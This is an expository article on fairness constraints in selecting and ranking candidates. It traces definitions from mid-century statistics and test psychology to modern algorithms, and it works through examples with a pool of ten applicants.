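# Fairness Constraints in Selecting and Ranking Candidates

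## What is a fair selection problem, and when is the decision made?

A decision maker faces a selection problem when there are more candidates than places, as when an employer hires four people from ten applicants or a university fills a class. The decision maker usually gives each candidate a score that estimates their quality and selects those with the highest scores. A fair selection problem adds a condition on who gets the places. The condition may concern groups, such as a minimum number of women, or individuals, such as a rule that nobody has a worse chance than a less qualified candidate. Statisticians, computer scientists, economists and operations researchers (who study how organisations allocate scarce resources) have worked on the problem, often using different terms for the same condition.

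Selection differs from the better-known problem of fair classification because places are limited. A bank can judge each loan application alone and approve every one that qualifies, but an employer with four vacancies cannot do the same, because each offer leaves one fewer vacancy for the other candidates. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), treats this dependence between candidates as the crucial difference between ranking people and classifying them.

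### A pool of ten

Ten people apply for four places. Six belong to group A and four to group B, and a test gives them these scores:

- Group A: 95, 90, 84, 80, 72, 65
- Group B: 88, 78, 70, 60

The ten applicants are the *pool*. A *score* is the decision maker's numerical estimate of a candidate's quality, and *utility* is the value of the selected set to the decision maker. The simplest measure of utility is the sum of the selected candidates' scores. By that measure, the best four candidates score 95, 90, 88 and 84, for a total of 357, and only one is from group B. If the employer requires at least two from B, the best set replaces A's 84 with B's 78, and the total falls to 351. The loss of six points, a little under 2 percent, is the *price of fairness* in this pool.

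Scores can be wrong, and the errors can be larger for one group than for another. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) gives the example of a university department with three posts open to any subfield. Citation counts and the style of reference letters vary so much between subfields that the raw numbers are not comparable. If the test in the pool of ten understated everyone in group B by seven points, B's true qualities would be 95, 85, 77 and 67. The set with two Bs would then have a total true quality of 365, compared with 364 for the top four by score. So a utility figure means little unless we know whether it sums scores or true qualities.

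### Conditions on groups

The employer's demand for two Bs is an example of *representation bounds*, which set a minimum and a maximum number of selected candidates from each group. Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish (2018), in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*, write these bounds as floorᵢ ≤ kᵢ ≤ ceilᵢ, where kᵢ is the number of people selected from group i and the kᵢ add up to the number of places, K. Someone has to choose the floors and ceilings, and one common choice is proportional representation, which gives a group with nᵢ of the N candidates K × nᵢ / N places. In the pool of ten, that is 2.4 places for A and 1.6 for B. Because these shares aren't whole numbers, Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest allowing each one to be rounded up or down. Two or three As and one or two Bs would then be acceptable, so both the top four and the set with two Bs would meet the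 bounds.

They also describe a looser aim, coverage, which requires only that every group appear in the selected set. Requiring just one member from each group risks tokenism, so a decision maker may set a higher minimum, such as five from each group, if there are enough places.

*Equal selection rates*, often called demographic parity in the literature, means that the decision maker selects the same share of each group. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) shows that when the number of places is fixed, this share must equal the selection rate for the whole pool. Here that rate is four in ten, so the employer would again need to select 2.4 As and 1.6 Bs.

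The *four-fifths rule* relaxes equality into a tolerance: the lowest group selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest. It comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC (2024), the US agency for employment discrimination, keeps in its regulations. Under them, enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer must then justify. (The legal force of the guidelines is now in doubt: OPM, the US government's personnel office, struck them from federal hiring rules after the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful.)

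There are only five ways to divide four places between the two groups.

| Places for A and B | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Best total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 349 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 357 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 351 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 331 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 296 |

None of them reaches 0.80. Moving one place from A to B overshoots the target and leaves group A with the lower rate. To pass, the employer would have to hire between 1.39 and 1.82 people from group B, and no whole number lies in that range. Neither prejudice nor test bias causes this. Zehlike and colleagues use a pool of four men and four women with four places, where choosing two of each gives exactly equal rates but loses two points out of 47.

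The guidelines allow agencies to disregard a large gap in rates if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and to look at a longer period if the numbers are too small to be reliable. Suppose the employer met an identical pool five times, choosing three As and one B in two of the rounds and two of each in the other three. Over the five rounds it would have hired 12 of 30 As and 8 of 20 Bs, or 40 percent of each group, even though every round failed the test.

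*Equal opportunity* looks only at qualified candidates and requires the decision maker to select the same share of them from each group. Whether a selection meets this requirement depends heavily on the minimum score that counts as qualified. Suppose for now that the scores are accurate and the cutoff is 84. Three As and one B qualify, and the top four includes all of them, so it satisfies equal opportunity even though B's overall selection rate is half of A's. The set with two Bs violates it because the employer has turned away a qualified A. If the cutoff is 75 instead, four As and two Bs qualify, and the top four violates equal opportunity because it contains three-quarters of the qualified As but only half of the qualified Bs.

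*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes a further difficulty. Equal selection rates can be checked from the decisions alone, but checking equal opportunity requires the true outcome for every candidate, including those the decision maker rejected. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Sequential Cohort Selection* (Nana and Dimitrakakis, 2025), a study of university admissions, uses an estimate instead. It calculates how much each applicant would add, on average, to the utility of the admitted class, and counts an applicant as qualified if the addition is at least the cost of admitting one student. This makes the condition usable, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

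### When the decision maker commits

So far the employer has looked at all ten scores before choosing anyone. This is called *observed-pool selection*. It makes representation bounds easy to meet because the employer can list the possible sets, discard those that break the bounds, and choose the best of the rest.

An *advance rule* is a selection policy that the decision maker fixes before knowing the pool and then uses for whoever applies. A cut-off score is a familiar example. A cut-off of 80 would have admitted five people from this pool, one more than the employer has places for, and a cut-off of 85 would have admitted three. Separate cut-offs of 85 for group A and 75 for group B select 95, 90, 88 and 78, which is the set with two Bs, but only because of what these ten scores happen to be. If the A who scored 84 had scored 86, the same cut-offs would have admitted five people. If the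 B who scored 78 had scored 74, they would have admitted three, including only one B.

Nana and Dimitrakakis fix the policy early so that applicants can know the admission criteria. Their policy gives each applicant a probability of admission based only on that applicant's own record, regardless of who else has applied. The university therefore cannot know the class size beforehand, so they penalize the policy for each student admitted instead of setting a hard limit on numbers. Some rules that can be published in advance do depend on the other applicants. For example, an employer could promise to take the two best scorers from each group, but could not select them until all the applications were in. For the purpose of counting places, this rule works like observed-pool selection.

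In *online selection* the decision maker accepts or rejects each candidate on arrival, before seeing later ones. Suppose the employer still wants at least two people from group B and knows that four will apply. Their scores, in order of arrival, are 78, 70, 88 and 60. The employer passes over the 78 and the 70, hoping for someone better, and hires the 88. Only one B is left, so it must hire the 60. Even if it also hires the two best As, its total score is 333, compared with 351 for an employer who sees everyone before choosing.

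Despite that handicap, some employers decide before seeing the whole pool, often because screening takes so much effort that they do better to stop once they have found someone good enough. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) gives the examples of technology companies that hire engineers throughout the year and searches for a chief executive. In the paper's basic model, the employer starts with only a probability distribution for each candidate's value, pays to interview a candidate, learns the true value, and then decides whom to interview or hire next.

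Real procedures also mix these timings. Stoyanovich and colleagues consider a decision maker who may keep a short waiting list, as colleges do, so that some decisions can wait. Nana and Dimitrakakis also study a university that keeps the same rule within each admissions year and revises it between years, using the grades of the students it admitted.

### When fairness is judged

Kearns and colleagues distinguish three stages at which one can judge whether a selection procedure is fair. *Ex ante* fairness concerns the stage before the pool is drawn, when an applicant's competitors are still a matter of chance. *Ex interim* fairness concerns the stage after the pool is drawn but before the decision maker runs any lottery. *Ex post* fairness concerns the final outcome.

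*Meritocratic fairness* is the condition that a less qualified candidate never has a better chance than a more qualified one. It can be guaranteed ex post, ex interim or ex ante, and these guarantees differ in how much an applicant may know and still be satisfied. An applicant who has seen the results and everyone's true quality can object to anything short of ex post fairness. One who knows the pool, but not yet the draw, should be content with an ex interim guarantee. An ex ante guarantee should satisfy only someone who knows nothing about the other applicants.

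The same three moments apply to conditions on groups, and with a lottery a condition can hold at one moment and fail at another. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) measures unfairness as the gap between the probability that a member of one group is selected and the probability for a member of the other. A lottery can close this gap even when no whole number of people from each group would give equal rates. If the employer takes the set with two Bs with probability 0.6 and the top four with probability 0.4, the applicants with 95, 90 and 88 are certain of a place, the A with 84 has a 40 percent chance, and the B with 78 has a 60 percent chance. The average chance is then 0.4 in each group, and the expected total is 353.4. The selection rates are equal ex interim, but they cannot be equal ex post, because both possible sets fail even the four-fifths rule.

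That lottery also gives a candidate who scored 78 a better chance than one who scored 84. Whether this wrongs the candidate with 84 depends on how we compare people across groups. *Individual fairness* conditions address this comparison by requiring that candidates who are similar for the task have similar chances. Kearns and colleagues measure quality by a person's standing within their own population. By that measure the two candidates are equal, as far as we can estimate from ten people, because each scored higher than half of their own group.

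A selection can be fair ex ante but unfair ex interim even without a lottery. Suppose that over many years the scores of groups A and B follow the same distribution, and the employer uses a single cut-off of 80. Before the pool is drawn, applicants from both groups have the same chance of being selected. But in this year's pool, the cut-off admits four of the six As and one of the four Bs. The long-run distribution is unlikely to reassure an applicant from group B who has seen these scores.

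### Committing and judging are separate

"Ex ante" and "ex post" fairness differ in when one judges fairness, which determines the chance events one averages over. This is separate from when the decision maker commits, which determines what it can know when it decides. So "ex ante fairness" does not mean fairness under a rule set in advance, nor does "ex post fairness" mean fairness in a decision made after seeing everyone.

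Kearns and colleagues study observed-pool selection, in which the algorithm receives every candidate's score before selecting anybody, and they ask about fairness at all three moments. Aminian and colleagues have their employer decide candidate by candidate, under constraints that "hold only on average" over all possible outcomes of the search. Equal expected numbers of hires from two groups would satisfy these constraints, even if the actual numbers differed in a given year. Stoyanovich and colleagues also study candidate-by-candidate decisions, but they apply their floors and ceilings to the people actually chosen, which is an ex post condition.

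Timing matters because guaranteeing a final head count requires facts about the pool that a decision maker who commits early does not have. An employer who has seen all ten applicants can guarantee two Bs by picking them. One who decides as each applicant arrives has to hold places back for Bs who have yet to appear, and has to know or guess how many are coming. An employer who fixes a probability for each type of applicant in advance controls only those probabilities, not the final head count. The crudest such rule admits each applicant independently with probability 0.4. It gives the two groups equal selection rates both ex ante and ex interim. Applied to the pool of ten, however, it fills exactly four places only about a quarter of the time, and it admits nobody from group B about 13% of the time.

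How much an imbalance in a single round matters depends partly on how often the decision maker will repeat the selection. Aminian and colleagues defend constraints on averages as natural for a firm that runs the same search repeatedly, since an imbalance in one round can even out over later ones. An employer that hires four people once has no later rounds, and even if it did, the applicants it rejected would not be in them.

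## How did statisticians and test psychologists first define fair selection?

Statisticians and test psychologists wrote formal rules for selection decades before computer scientists took up the subject. In the 1950s, statisticians asked how to avoid missing a good candidate when every measurement contains error. Their rules included no conditions on how groups were treated. In the 1960s and 1970s, American test psychologists asked when an employer or college was using a test fairly on Black and white applicants. They proposed many conditions for treating groups fairly but never agreed on one.

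### Candidates measured with error

Gupta and Panchapakesan's survey *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (1971) gives varieties of wheat, the output of factories, and contenders for an award as examples of the candidates statisticians compared. The statisticians called each candidate a "population" because it stands for all the measurements one could take of it. Its true quality is the average of those measurements, but the experimenter sees only a sample.

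In 1954 Robert Bechhofer proposed a way to pick the single best population. The experimenter chooses a probability, P*, and the smallest gap between the best and second best that matters, then takes enough measurements to pick the true best with probability at least P* whenever the real gap is at least that large. The method guarantees nothing if the gap is smaller. Shanti Gupta's 1956 procedure doesn't require the experimenter to specify a gap. It selects every population whose sample average lies within a fixed distance of the highest one. That distance is wide enough for the selected set to contain the true best with probability at least P*, whatever the true qualities are.

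The drawback is that the experimenter cannot fix in advance how many populations will be selected. Yang notes in *Some Results in the Theory of Subset Selection Procedures* that the size of the selected set in Gupta's approach depends on the observed outcome. According to Gupta and Panchapakesan, the worst case for normally distributed measurements occurs when all k populations are equally good. The procedure then selects kP* of them on average, or nine out of ten if P* is 0.9.

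### Keeping everyone who meets a standard

Gupta and Sobel (1958), in *On Selecting a Subset Which Contains All Populations Better Than a Standard*, moved from selecting the best population to selecting all those better than a given standard. Their procedure selects a set that includes all of them with probability at least P*.

The pool of ten applicants can show how this works. Suppose each score is the average of n = 4 tests, each test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ = 6, and the standard, μ₀, is 80. The average of four tests then has a standard error of σ/√n = 3. In the form given by Gupta and Yang (1981), in *Isotonic Procedures for Selecting Populations Better Than a Control under Ordering Prior*, the rule selects candidate i if

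x̄ᵢ ≥ μ₀ − dσ/√n, where Φ(d) = P*^(1/k).

Here x̄ᵢ is the candidate's average score, k is the number of candidates, and Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. A candidate whose true quality is exactly 80 clears this cut-off with probability Φ(d), and a better candidate has a higher chance. The hardest case is a pool in which all k candidates have a true quality of exactly 80, because the rule must then keep all of them. If the errors are independent, the probability of keeping them all is Φ(d)ᵏ, and setting this equal to P* gives the formula.

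With ten candidates and P* = 0.9, Φ(d) is 0.9895 and d is 2.31. The cut-off is therefore 80 − 2.31 × 3 = 73.1. Six people pass: the As with 95, 90, 84 and 80, and the Bs with 88 and 78. If each applicant had taken only one test, the cut-off would drop to 66.1 and eight would pass. If the employer kept the four tests but wanted a P* of 0.99, the cut-off would be 70.7 and seven would pass.

An employer with four places would still have to choose among the selected candidates. The guarantee protects good candidates from rejection but does much less to keep the others out. For example, someone with a true quality of 75 has about a 74 percent chance of passing the 73.1 cut-off. Gupta and Panchapakesan describe later work on both difficulties. In 1961 Erich Lehmann set a minimum for the expected number of good populations selected and then looked for the rule with the fewest false positives. In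 1968 Desu and Sobel went back to a set of fixed size and calculated how small it could be and still contain the t best populations with the required probability. Their calculation required Bechhofer's assumption of a gap.

The employer can work out the figure of 73.1 before anyone sits a test, provided it knows how many people will apply, so this is an advance rule even though the employer applies it to observed scores. The probability P* describes how the rule performs over all the errors that might occur. It does not mean that, once the scores are in, these particular six have a 90 percent chance of including everyone who is good enough. Gupta's procedure for finding the best is also fixed in advance, but its cut-off depends on the top score, so the employer has to see all the scores before deciding on anyone.

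These procedures do not refer to groups, but they do determine how to treat people whose scores are less reliable. If some applicants take more tests than others, the same value of d still works, with each person's own n in the formula. Someone tested once then faces a cut-off of 66.1 and someone tested four times faces 73.1, which favors the person with the less reliable score. The selection method most common among test psychologists had the opposite effect.

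### From fair tests to fair use of tests

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money, and critics soon asked whether standardized tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the mathematical work that followed. Much of it concerned the relation between a test score and a *criterion*, the later result the test is meant to predict, such as college grades.

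Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased in favour of or against a group if its predictions for members of that group were consistently too high or too low. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the main US college admission test, with the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At two of them, the same prediction line fitted both groups. At the third, the line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Cleary (1968) is a journal version of the report. Temp (1971), in a report also called *Test Bias*, made the same kind of comparison at 13 institutions.

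These results depend on grades being a fair measure of what students achieved. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that those discussing the issue had taken this for granted. Hutchinson and Mitchell mention larger studies that also found the SAT overpredicting Black students' grades. They suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than the grades, a situation Cleary's method could not detect.

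A college that follows Cleary's definition predicts each applicant's grades, using separate equations for different groups if necessary, and admits those with the highest predictions. In *Bias in Selection*, a 1973 comparison of six definitions, Nancy Cole pointed out that this can disadvantage applicants from a group for which the test predicts poorly. If scores are only weakly related to later grades in that group, each member's predicted grades stay close to the group's average, and even a high scorer may fall short of a demanding cut-off.

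The same thing happens under Robert Guion's 1966 definition, which Einhorn and Bass turned into a selection rule in 1971. Guion said that unfair discrimination exists when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired for it. Cole named this the employer's model, because the employer decides how much risk of failure to accept and applies that limit to everyone.

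Thorndike focused on the fairness of how a test is used rather than of the test itself. He proposed that an institution select from each group in proportion to the share of that group that would succeed. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. This may require different cut-offs for the two groups, even when the same prediction line fits both.

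Cole started from the applicant who would succeed if given the chance. Such a person, Cole argued, should have the same probability of selection whichever group they belong to:

Pr(X > x₁ | Y > y*, group 1) = Pr(X > x₂ | Y > y*, group 2).

X is the test score, Y the criterion, y* the level that counts as success, and x₁ and x₂ the cut-offs for the two groups. If the test predicts badly for one group, the institution generally has to take more people from that group to give its capable members the same chance. Cole accepted this consequence because it puts the burden of finding a better test on the institution, which chose the current one.

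The disagreement was partly about whether fairness had to be settled before the applicants were known. Cleary worked for Educational Testing Service, a test maker, and Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that a test maker may not know who will take its test or how many places a college will have. In that case, fairness has to be a property of the test. Thorndike and Cole wrote for the institution that uses the scores and can still choose its cut-offs. Even so, Cole's rule calculates those cut-offs from past data and matches only the expected number of people selected to the places available, so it holds only on average.

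### One pool under six definitions

A larger pool shows how far apart the definitions are. Suppose 400 people from each group apply for 200 places, and their scores fall into three bands:

- Group A: 160 high, 120 middle, 120 low
- Group B: 40 high, 80 middle, 280 low

In both groups, 90 percent of the high scorers, 60 percent of the middle scorers and 30 percent of the low scorers would succeed. The test is unbiased in Cleary's sense because a given score predicts the same chance of success in either group. Altogether, 252 As and 168 Bs would succeed. The employer always takes the highest scorers within each group, so the definitions affect only how many places each group gets. In 1973, Robert Linn described the condition in the second row but did not recommend it.

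| Definition | What the employer must do | Places for A and B | Of these, would succeed | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary, Guion | Treat people with the same predicted success alike | 160 and 40 | 144 and 36 | 180 |
| Linn | Have the same success rate among those selected from each group | 160 and 40 | 144 and 36 | 180 |
| Thorndike | Give places in proportion to the number who would succeed | 120 and 80 | 108 and 60 | 168 |
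| Cole | Select the same share of those who would succeed | 110 and 90 | 99 and 66 | 165 |
| Equal selection rates | Select the same share of each group | 100 and 100 | 90 and 72 | 162 |
| Darlington | Add a chosen bonus, here 0.4, to each B's chance of success | 80 and 120 | 72 and 84 | 156 |

Group B gets between 40 and 120 places depending on the rule, even though the facts about the applicants are the same. Under Cleary's rule, 57 percent of the As who would succeed get a place, but only 21 percent of the Bs who would. Most of the capable Bs are in the middle and low bands, where the employer can't tell them apart from people who would fail. So an imperfect test can shut out a much larger share of one group's capable members than the other's without being biased in Cleary's sense.

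Cole found the same pattern in a hypothetical case with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. The prediction line was the same for both groups, but the minority's average was lower. Cleary's and Guion's rules selected four or five minority applicants, Thorndike's selected 13 and Cole's own selected 16. Across five such cases, switching from Guion's rule to Cole's reduced the expected success rate most in two, from 88 to 81 percent and from 81 to 75 percent. Cole considered these reductions modest, though an institution that spends heavily on each person it selects might not.

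The bonus in the last row comes from Richard Darlington, who in 1971 put the competing definitions into a common form. He used three correlations: between group and score, between group and criterion, and between score and criterion. Suppose group and criterion have a correlation of 0.2, and score and criterion have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between group and score in a fair test would then be:

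- 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 under Cleary's definition
- 0.2 under Thorndike's
- 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if group has no further relation to the score once the criterion is known, a condition that Cole's rule satisfies
- 0 if group and score should be unrelated

As the test becomes less predictive, Cleary's definition permits a larger gap in scores, while the condition that Cole's rule satisfies permits a smaller one. If the correlation between score and criterion fell below 0.2, Cleary's definition would require a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are compatible only if the test predicts perfectly or the criterion is unrelated to group.

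He concluded that no formula could replace a judgement about how much the institution wants members of each group. He proposed stating that judgement as a number of points, k, on the criterion, so that a minority applicant with a predicted result of Y counts as equal to a majority applicant with Y + k. The table adapts this to a criterion with only two outcomes. A bonus below 0.3 changes nothing, and one between 0.3 and 0.6 puts all the middle-scoring Bs ahead of the high-scoring As.

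### The mirror-image objection

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick raised a new difficulty for these definitions. A principle for selecting people who would succeed has a counterpart for rejecting people who would fail. The two usually require different selections, yet it is hard to see why anyone should accept one without the other.

In the pool of 800, 148 As and 232 Bs would fail. If Thorndike's principle is right for places, it seems equally right to divide the 600 rejections in proportion to these numbers. Group A would then get 166 places and group B 34, compared with 120 and 80 under Thorndike's rule. Cole's rule, applied to rejections, would reject the same share of those who would fail in each group. This gives A about 122 places and B about 78, compared with 110 and 90 under Cole's original rule. Linn's condition, applied to rejections, requires that the same share of the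 rejected candidates in each group would have failed. The employer would have to give all 200 places to group A to meet it.

The objection is strongest against Thorndike. His rule and its mirror image agree only if both groups have the same success rate or the number of places equals the number of applicants who would succeed, which is 420 in this pool. An employer with fewer places than capable applicants therefore can't satisfy both unless the groups are equally successful.

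The objection is weaker against Cole. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a mistake in Petersen and Novick's argument that Cole's condition and its mirror image can hold together only when the groups have equal success rates. A test might pass 80 percent of those who would succeed and 20 percent of those who would fail, in both groups. Selecting everyone who passes then satisfies both conditions whatever the success rates are, and if there are too few places, a lottery among those who pass still satisfies both. The conflict in the pool of 800 comes from how its scores are distributed.

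Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity between groups with expected utility. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) developed a model in which the institution assigns a value to each possible outcome and makes the selection with the highest expected total. This approach leads to the optimal thresholds of later work. It cannot produce the kind of contradiction that Thorndike's rule does, but someone has to choose the values. In the pool of 800, middle-scoring Bs move ahead of high-scoring As once a success from group B is valued at more than 1.5 times a success from group A. People who disagreed about Cole's rule and Thorndike's could disagree just as much about how to value successes from the two groups.

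### Why the debate stopped, and what came back

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject, which opened with Petersen and Novick's article. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped. The participants had largely recognized that their formulas expressed different values. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and needed explicit discussion, and Hunter and Schmidt traced the definitions to rival ethical positions, such as individualism and proportional representation. Researchers could show statistically that two definitions conflicted but could not choose between them on statistical grounds. In 2001, Cole called the results of the whole effort disappointing.

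Test makers turned from asking whom a college should admit to a narrower problem that they could solve. They looked for individual test questions that people of equal ability answered correctly at different rates in different groups. They usually used the total test score as the measure of ability, so they did not have to wait for grades. In 1978, employers got the four-fifths rule, which requires no estimate of who would have succeeded.

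Researchers in machine learning arrived at many of the same definitions after 2011. Cole's rule is identical to what Moritz Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity in 2016. Adding the same requirement for candidates who would fail gives what they called equalized odds. Linn's condition is now called predictive parity, and Guion's is a special case of individual fairness. Darlington's zero correlation between group and score is a weaker form of demographic parity. Thorndike's rule has no common modern name, although Hutchinson and Mitchell see a resemblance to methods in economics for dividing goods fairly. They also connect later work on rankings to Jones's 1973 condition that, for every n, a group should have as many members among the top n candidates by score as among the top n by actual performance.

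## How is the best fair set found once every candidate has been seen?

An employer with ten applicants and four places can easily check every possible set, because there are only 210. This is infeasible for larger pools, since there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 people from 1,000. A simple shortcut exists when every candidate belongs to exactly one group and utility is the sum of the scores. The task is then to choose K people with the highest total score, subject to a floor and a ceiling on the number chosen from each group.

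### The greedy method

1. Check that the bounds can be met. Each group needs enough members to fill its floor, and no floor may exceed its ceiling. The floors must add up to no more than K. The ceilings, or the group sizes where these are smaller, must add up to at least K.
2. From each group, take the highest scorers until the group has reached its floor.
3. Put everyone left into one list in order of score. Go down the list and take each candidate unless their group is already at its ceiling. Stop when K people have places.

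Suppose the employer wants at least two Bs from the pool of ten. Step 2 takes the Bs with 88 and 78, and step 3 adds the As with 95 and 90, for a total of 351. If the employer instead wants at least one B and at most two As, step 2 takes only the B with 88. Step 3 takes the As with 95 and 90, skips the As with 84 and 80, and takes the B with 78, which gives the same set.

Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it takes the best candidate available at each step and never undoes a choice. An exchange argument shows that this method always finds the best answer, though greedy methods often don't.

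If a rival set of K people meets the bounds but leaves out someone who scored higher than a selected member of the same group, swapping the two does not lower the total or change the group counts. So we can assume that the rival set, like the greedy set, contains the top scorers from each group, and that the two sets differ only in how many people they take from each.

If they differ, some group G has more members in the greedy set than in the rival, and some group H has fewer. Let x be the highest-scoring member of G missing from the rival, and y the lowest-scoring member of H in the rival. The greedy method took x in step 3, because the rival meets G's floor without x. The greedy method never took y, and H's ceiling can't be the reason, because the rival has more members of H and still meets that ceiling. So x must have come before y in the list, which means x's score is at least as high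 as y's.

Replacing y with x in the rival set does not lower its total. Group G still has no more members than in the greedy set, so it is within its ceiling, and H still has no fewer, so it meets its floor. Each swap brings the rival closer to the greedy set, and repeated swaps eventually make the two identical without lowering the rival's total. No rival can therefore have a higher total than the greedy set.

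### Reserved seats

Laws and school policies often use reserved seats instead of floors. If the employer reserves one of the four seats for group B and leaves the other three open to everyone, the result depends on which seat the employer fills first.

If the employer fills the reserved seat first, it goes to the B who scored 88. The open seats then go to the As who scored 95, 90 and 84, so the employer hires one B. If the employer fills the reserved seat last, the open seats go to the candidates who scored 95, 90 and 88. The reserved seat then goes to the best remaining B, who scored 78, so the employer hires two Bs.

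In general, suppose r of the K seats are reserved for group B. Filling them first gives B the larger of r and the number of places it would have won with no reserve, which is equivalent to a floor of r. Filling them last gives B r places on top of whatever it wins in open competition for the other K − r, and no fixed floor reproduces this rule. If the best B had scored 83 instead of 88, all three open seats would have gone to As, and even the reserve-last rule would have selected only one B.

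Boston ran into this difficulty with its public schools, which reserved half the seats at each school for children living within walking distance. Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez (2018), in *Reserve Design*, found that the city filled those seats first, and that the result was nearly the same as having no reserve. Lottery numbers broke ties between children with equal priority. The neighbourhood children with the best numbers took the reserved seats, so those left to compete for the open half had worse numbers than their rivals from elsewhere. Once this became widely understood, Boston dropped the reserve.

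Indian law has a name for each rule, as Sönmez and Yenmez (2022) describe in *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*. "Vertical" reservations are mainly for disadvantaged castes and tribes. A member of these groups who earns an open seat on merit does not use up a reserved one, as when reserved seats are filled last. "Horizontal" reservations, such as those for women or people with disabilities, are minimum guarantees, so people who would have got in anyway count towards them. A woman from a disadvantaged caste can be eligible for both kinds. Under a procedure that the Supreme Court approved in 1995 and abandoned in 2020, such a woman could lose to a lower-scoring woman from outside those castes, because she could not claim an open seat set aside for women.

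### When groups overlap

The exchange argument works only if each candidate counts towards just one group. Suppose an employer has two places, must hire at least one woman and at least one member of group B, and has four applicants: a group A man scoring 95, a group B man scoring 90, a group A woman scoring 89 and a group B woman scoring 88. Choosing the highest-scoring eligible person for each requirement selects the group A woman and the group B man, for a total of 179. The best choice is the group B woman, who meets both requirements, and the group A man, for a total of 183. A single swap can change both the number of women and the number of group B members, so a swap made to meet one requirement can violate the other.

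An efficient exact method still exists for two attributes. On, Schieber and Basu Roy (2026), in *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases*, study image searches that must return an exact number of people of each gender, ethnicity and age group. Their problem becomes a selection problem if we replace an image's closeness to the query with a candidate's score. For two attributes they use minimum-cost flow, a standard method for sending goods through a network. We can picture each gender as a source, each ethnic group as a destination, and each candidate as a link that carries at most one unit from their gender to their ethnic group. The required counts fix how much leaves each source and reaches each destination. The minimum-cost flow gives the best set, and because all the capacities are whole numbers, each candidate is either selected or not.

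With three attributes, even deciding whether any set satisfies the counts is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the input size) would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. On and colleagues prove the hardness using *three-dimensional matching*, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given three lists of k items each and a collection of triples, each containing one item from every list, the problem is to decide whether some k of the triples use every item exactly once.

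Three-dimensional matching becomes a selection problem if each triple is treated as a candidate whose gender, ethnicity and age group are the triple's three items. The fairness constraints then require exactly one selected candidate for every value of every attribute. A set of k candidates meets these constraints only if the corresponding triples use every item exactly once, so a method that always found a fair set quickly would also solve three-dimensional matching quickly. Because this argument doesn't use the scores, accepting a lower total score would not make the problem easier.

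The proof uses attributes with as many values as there are places, but real attributes usually have few values. On and colleagues' example has three genders, six ethnic groups and three age bands, which make 54 combinations. Candidates with the same combination differ only in score, so an employer only has to decide how many people to take from each combination. For eight places, there are still about 2.9 billion ways to do this. On and colleagues use integer programming, which can rule out many possibilities at once but may be slow in bad cases.

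Another solution is to set separate bounds for every combination. Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest treating three races and two genders as a single attribute with six values. The groups are then disjoint, so the greedy method works again. But the employer has to decide how many people it wants from each of the six groups, which is much more detailed than setting a quota for women and a quota for each race.

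### When candidates duplicate each other

Adding up scores assumes that a candidate is worth the same whoever else gets a place. A second statistician may add less to a team than the first did. A utility function f is *submodular* if a candidate e never adds more to a larger set X than to a smaller set Y inside it:

f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y) ≥ f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X), where Y ⊆ X and e is not in X.

The number of different skills a team covers is submodular. Suppose an employer with two places has three applicants: one with skills 1, 2, 4 and 5, one with skills 1, 2 and 3, and one with skills 4, 5 and 6. A greedy employer takes the first applicant, after which either of the others adds only one skill, for a total of five. The second and third applicants together have all six. Submodularity allows for people who duplicate each other, but the guarantees below do not apply when people are worth more together,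 such as two specialists who are useless apart.

Maximizing a submodular function is NP-hard in general, even without fairness constraints, so researchers look for algorithms that guarantee a fraction of the best possible value. *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization* (Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski, 2025) reviews the known guarantees when f never decreases as the set grows. For a fixed number of places, the best guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Floors and ceilings on disjoint groups do not lower it, because the sets that an employer could still complete into a fair set form a *matroid*. This is a family of sets that contains every subset of each of its sets, and in which the smaller of any two sets of different sizes can gain a member from the larger and stay in the family.

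The problem becomes much harder with a second restriction, such as a limit on how many people each department may hire. A 2023 algorithm guarantees almost a quarter of the best value but only half of each required minimum, rounded down, so a minimum of one becomes zero. A 2024 algorithm guarantees 63 percent of the best value on average, but it meets the minimums and maximums only on average.

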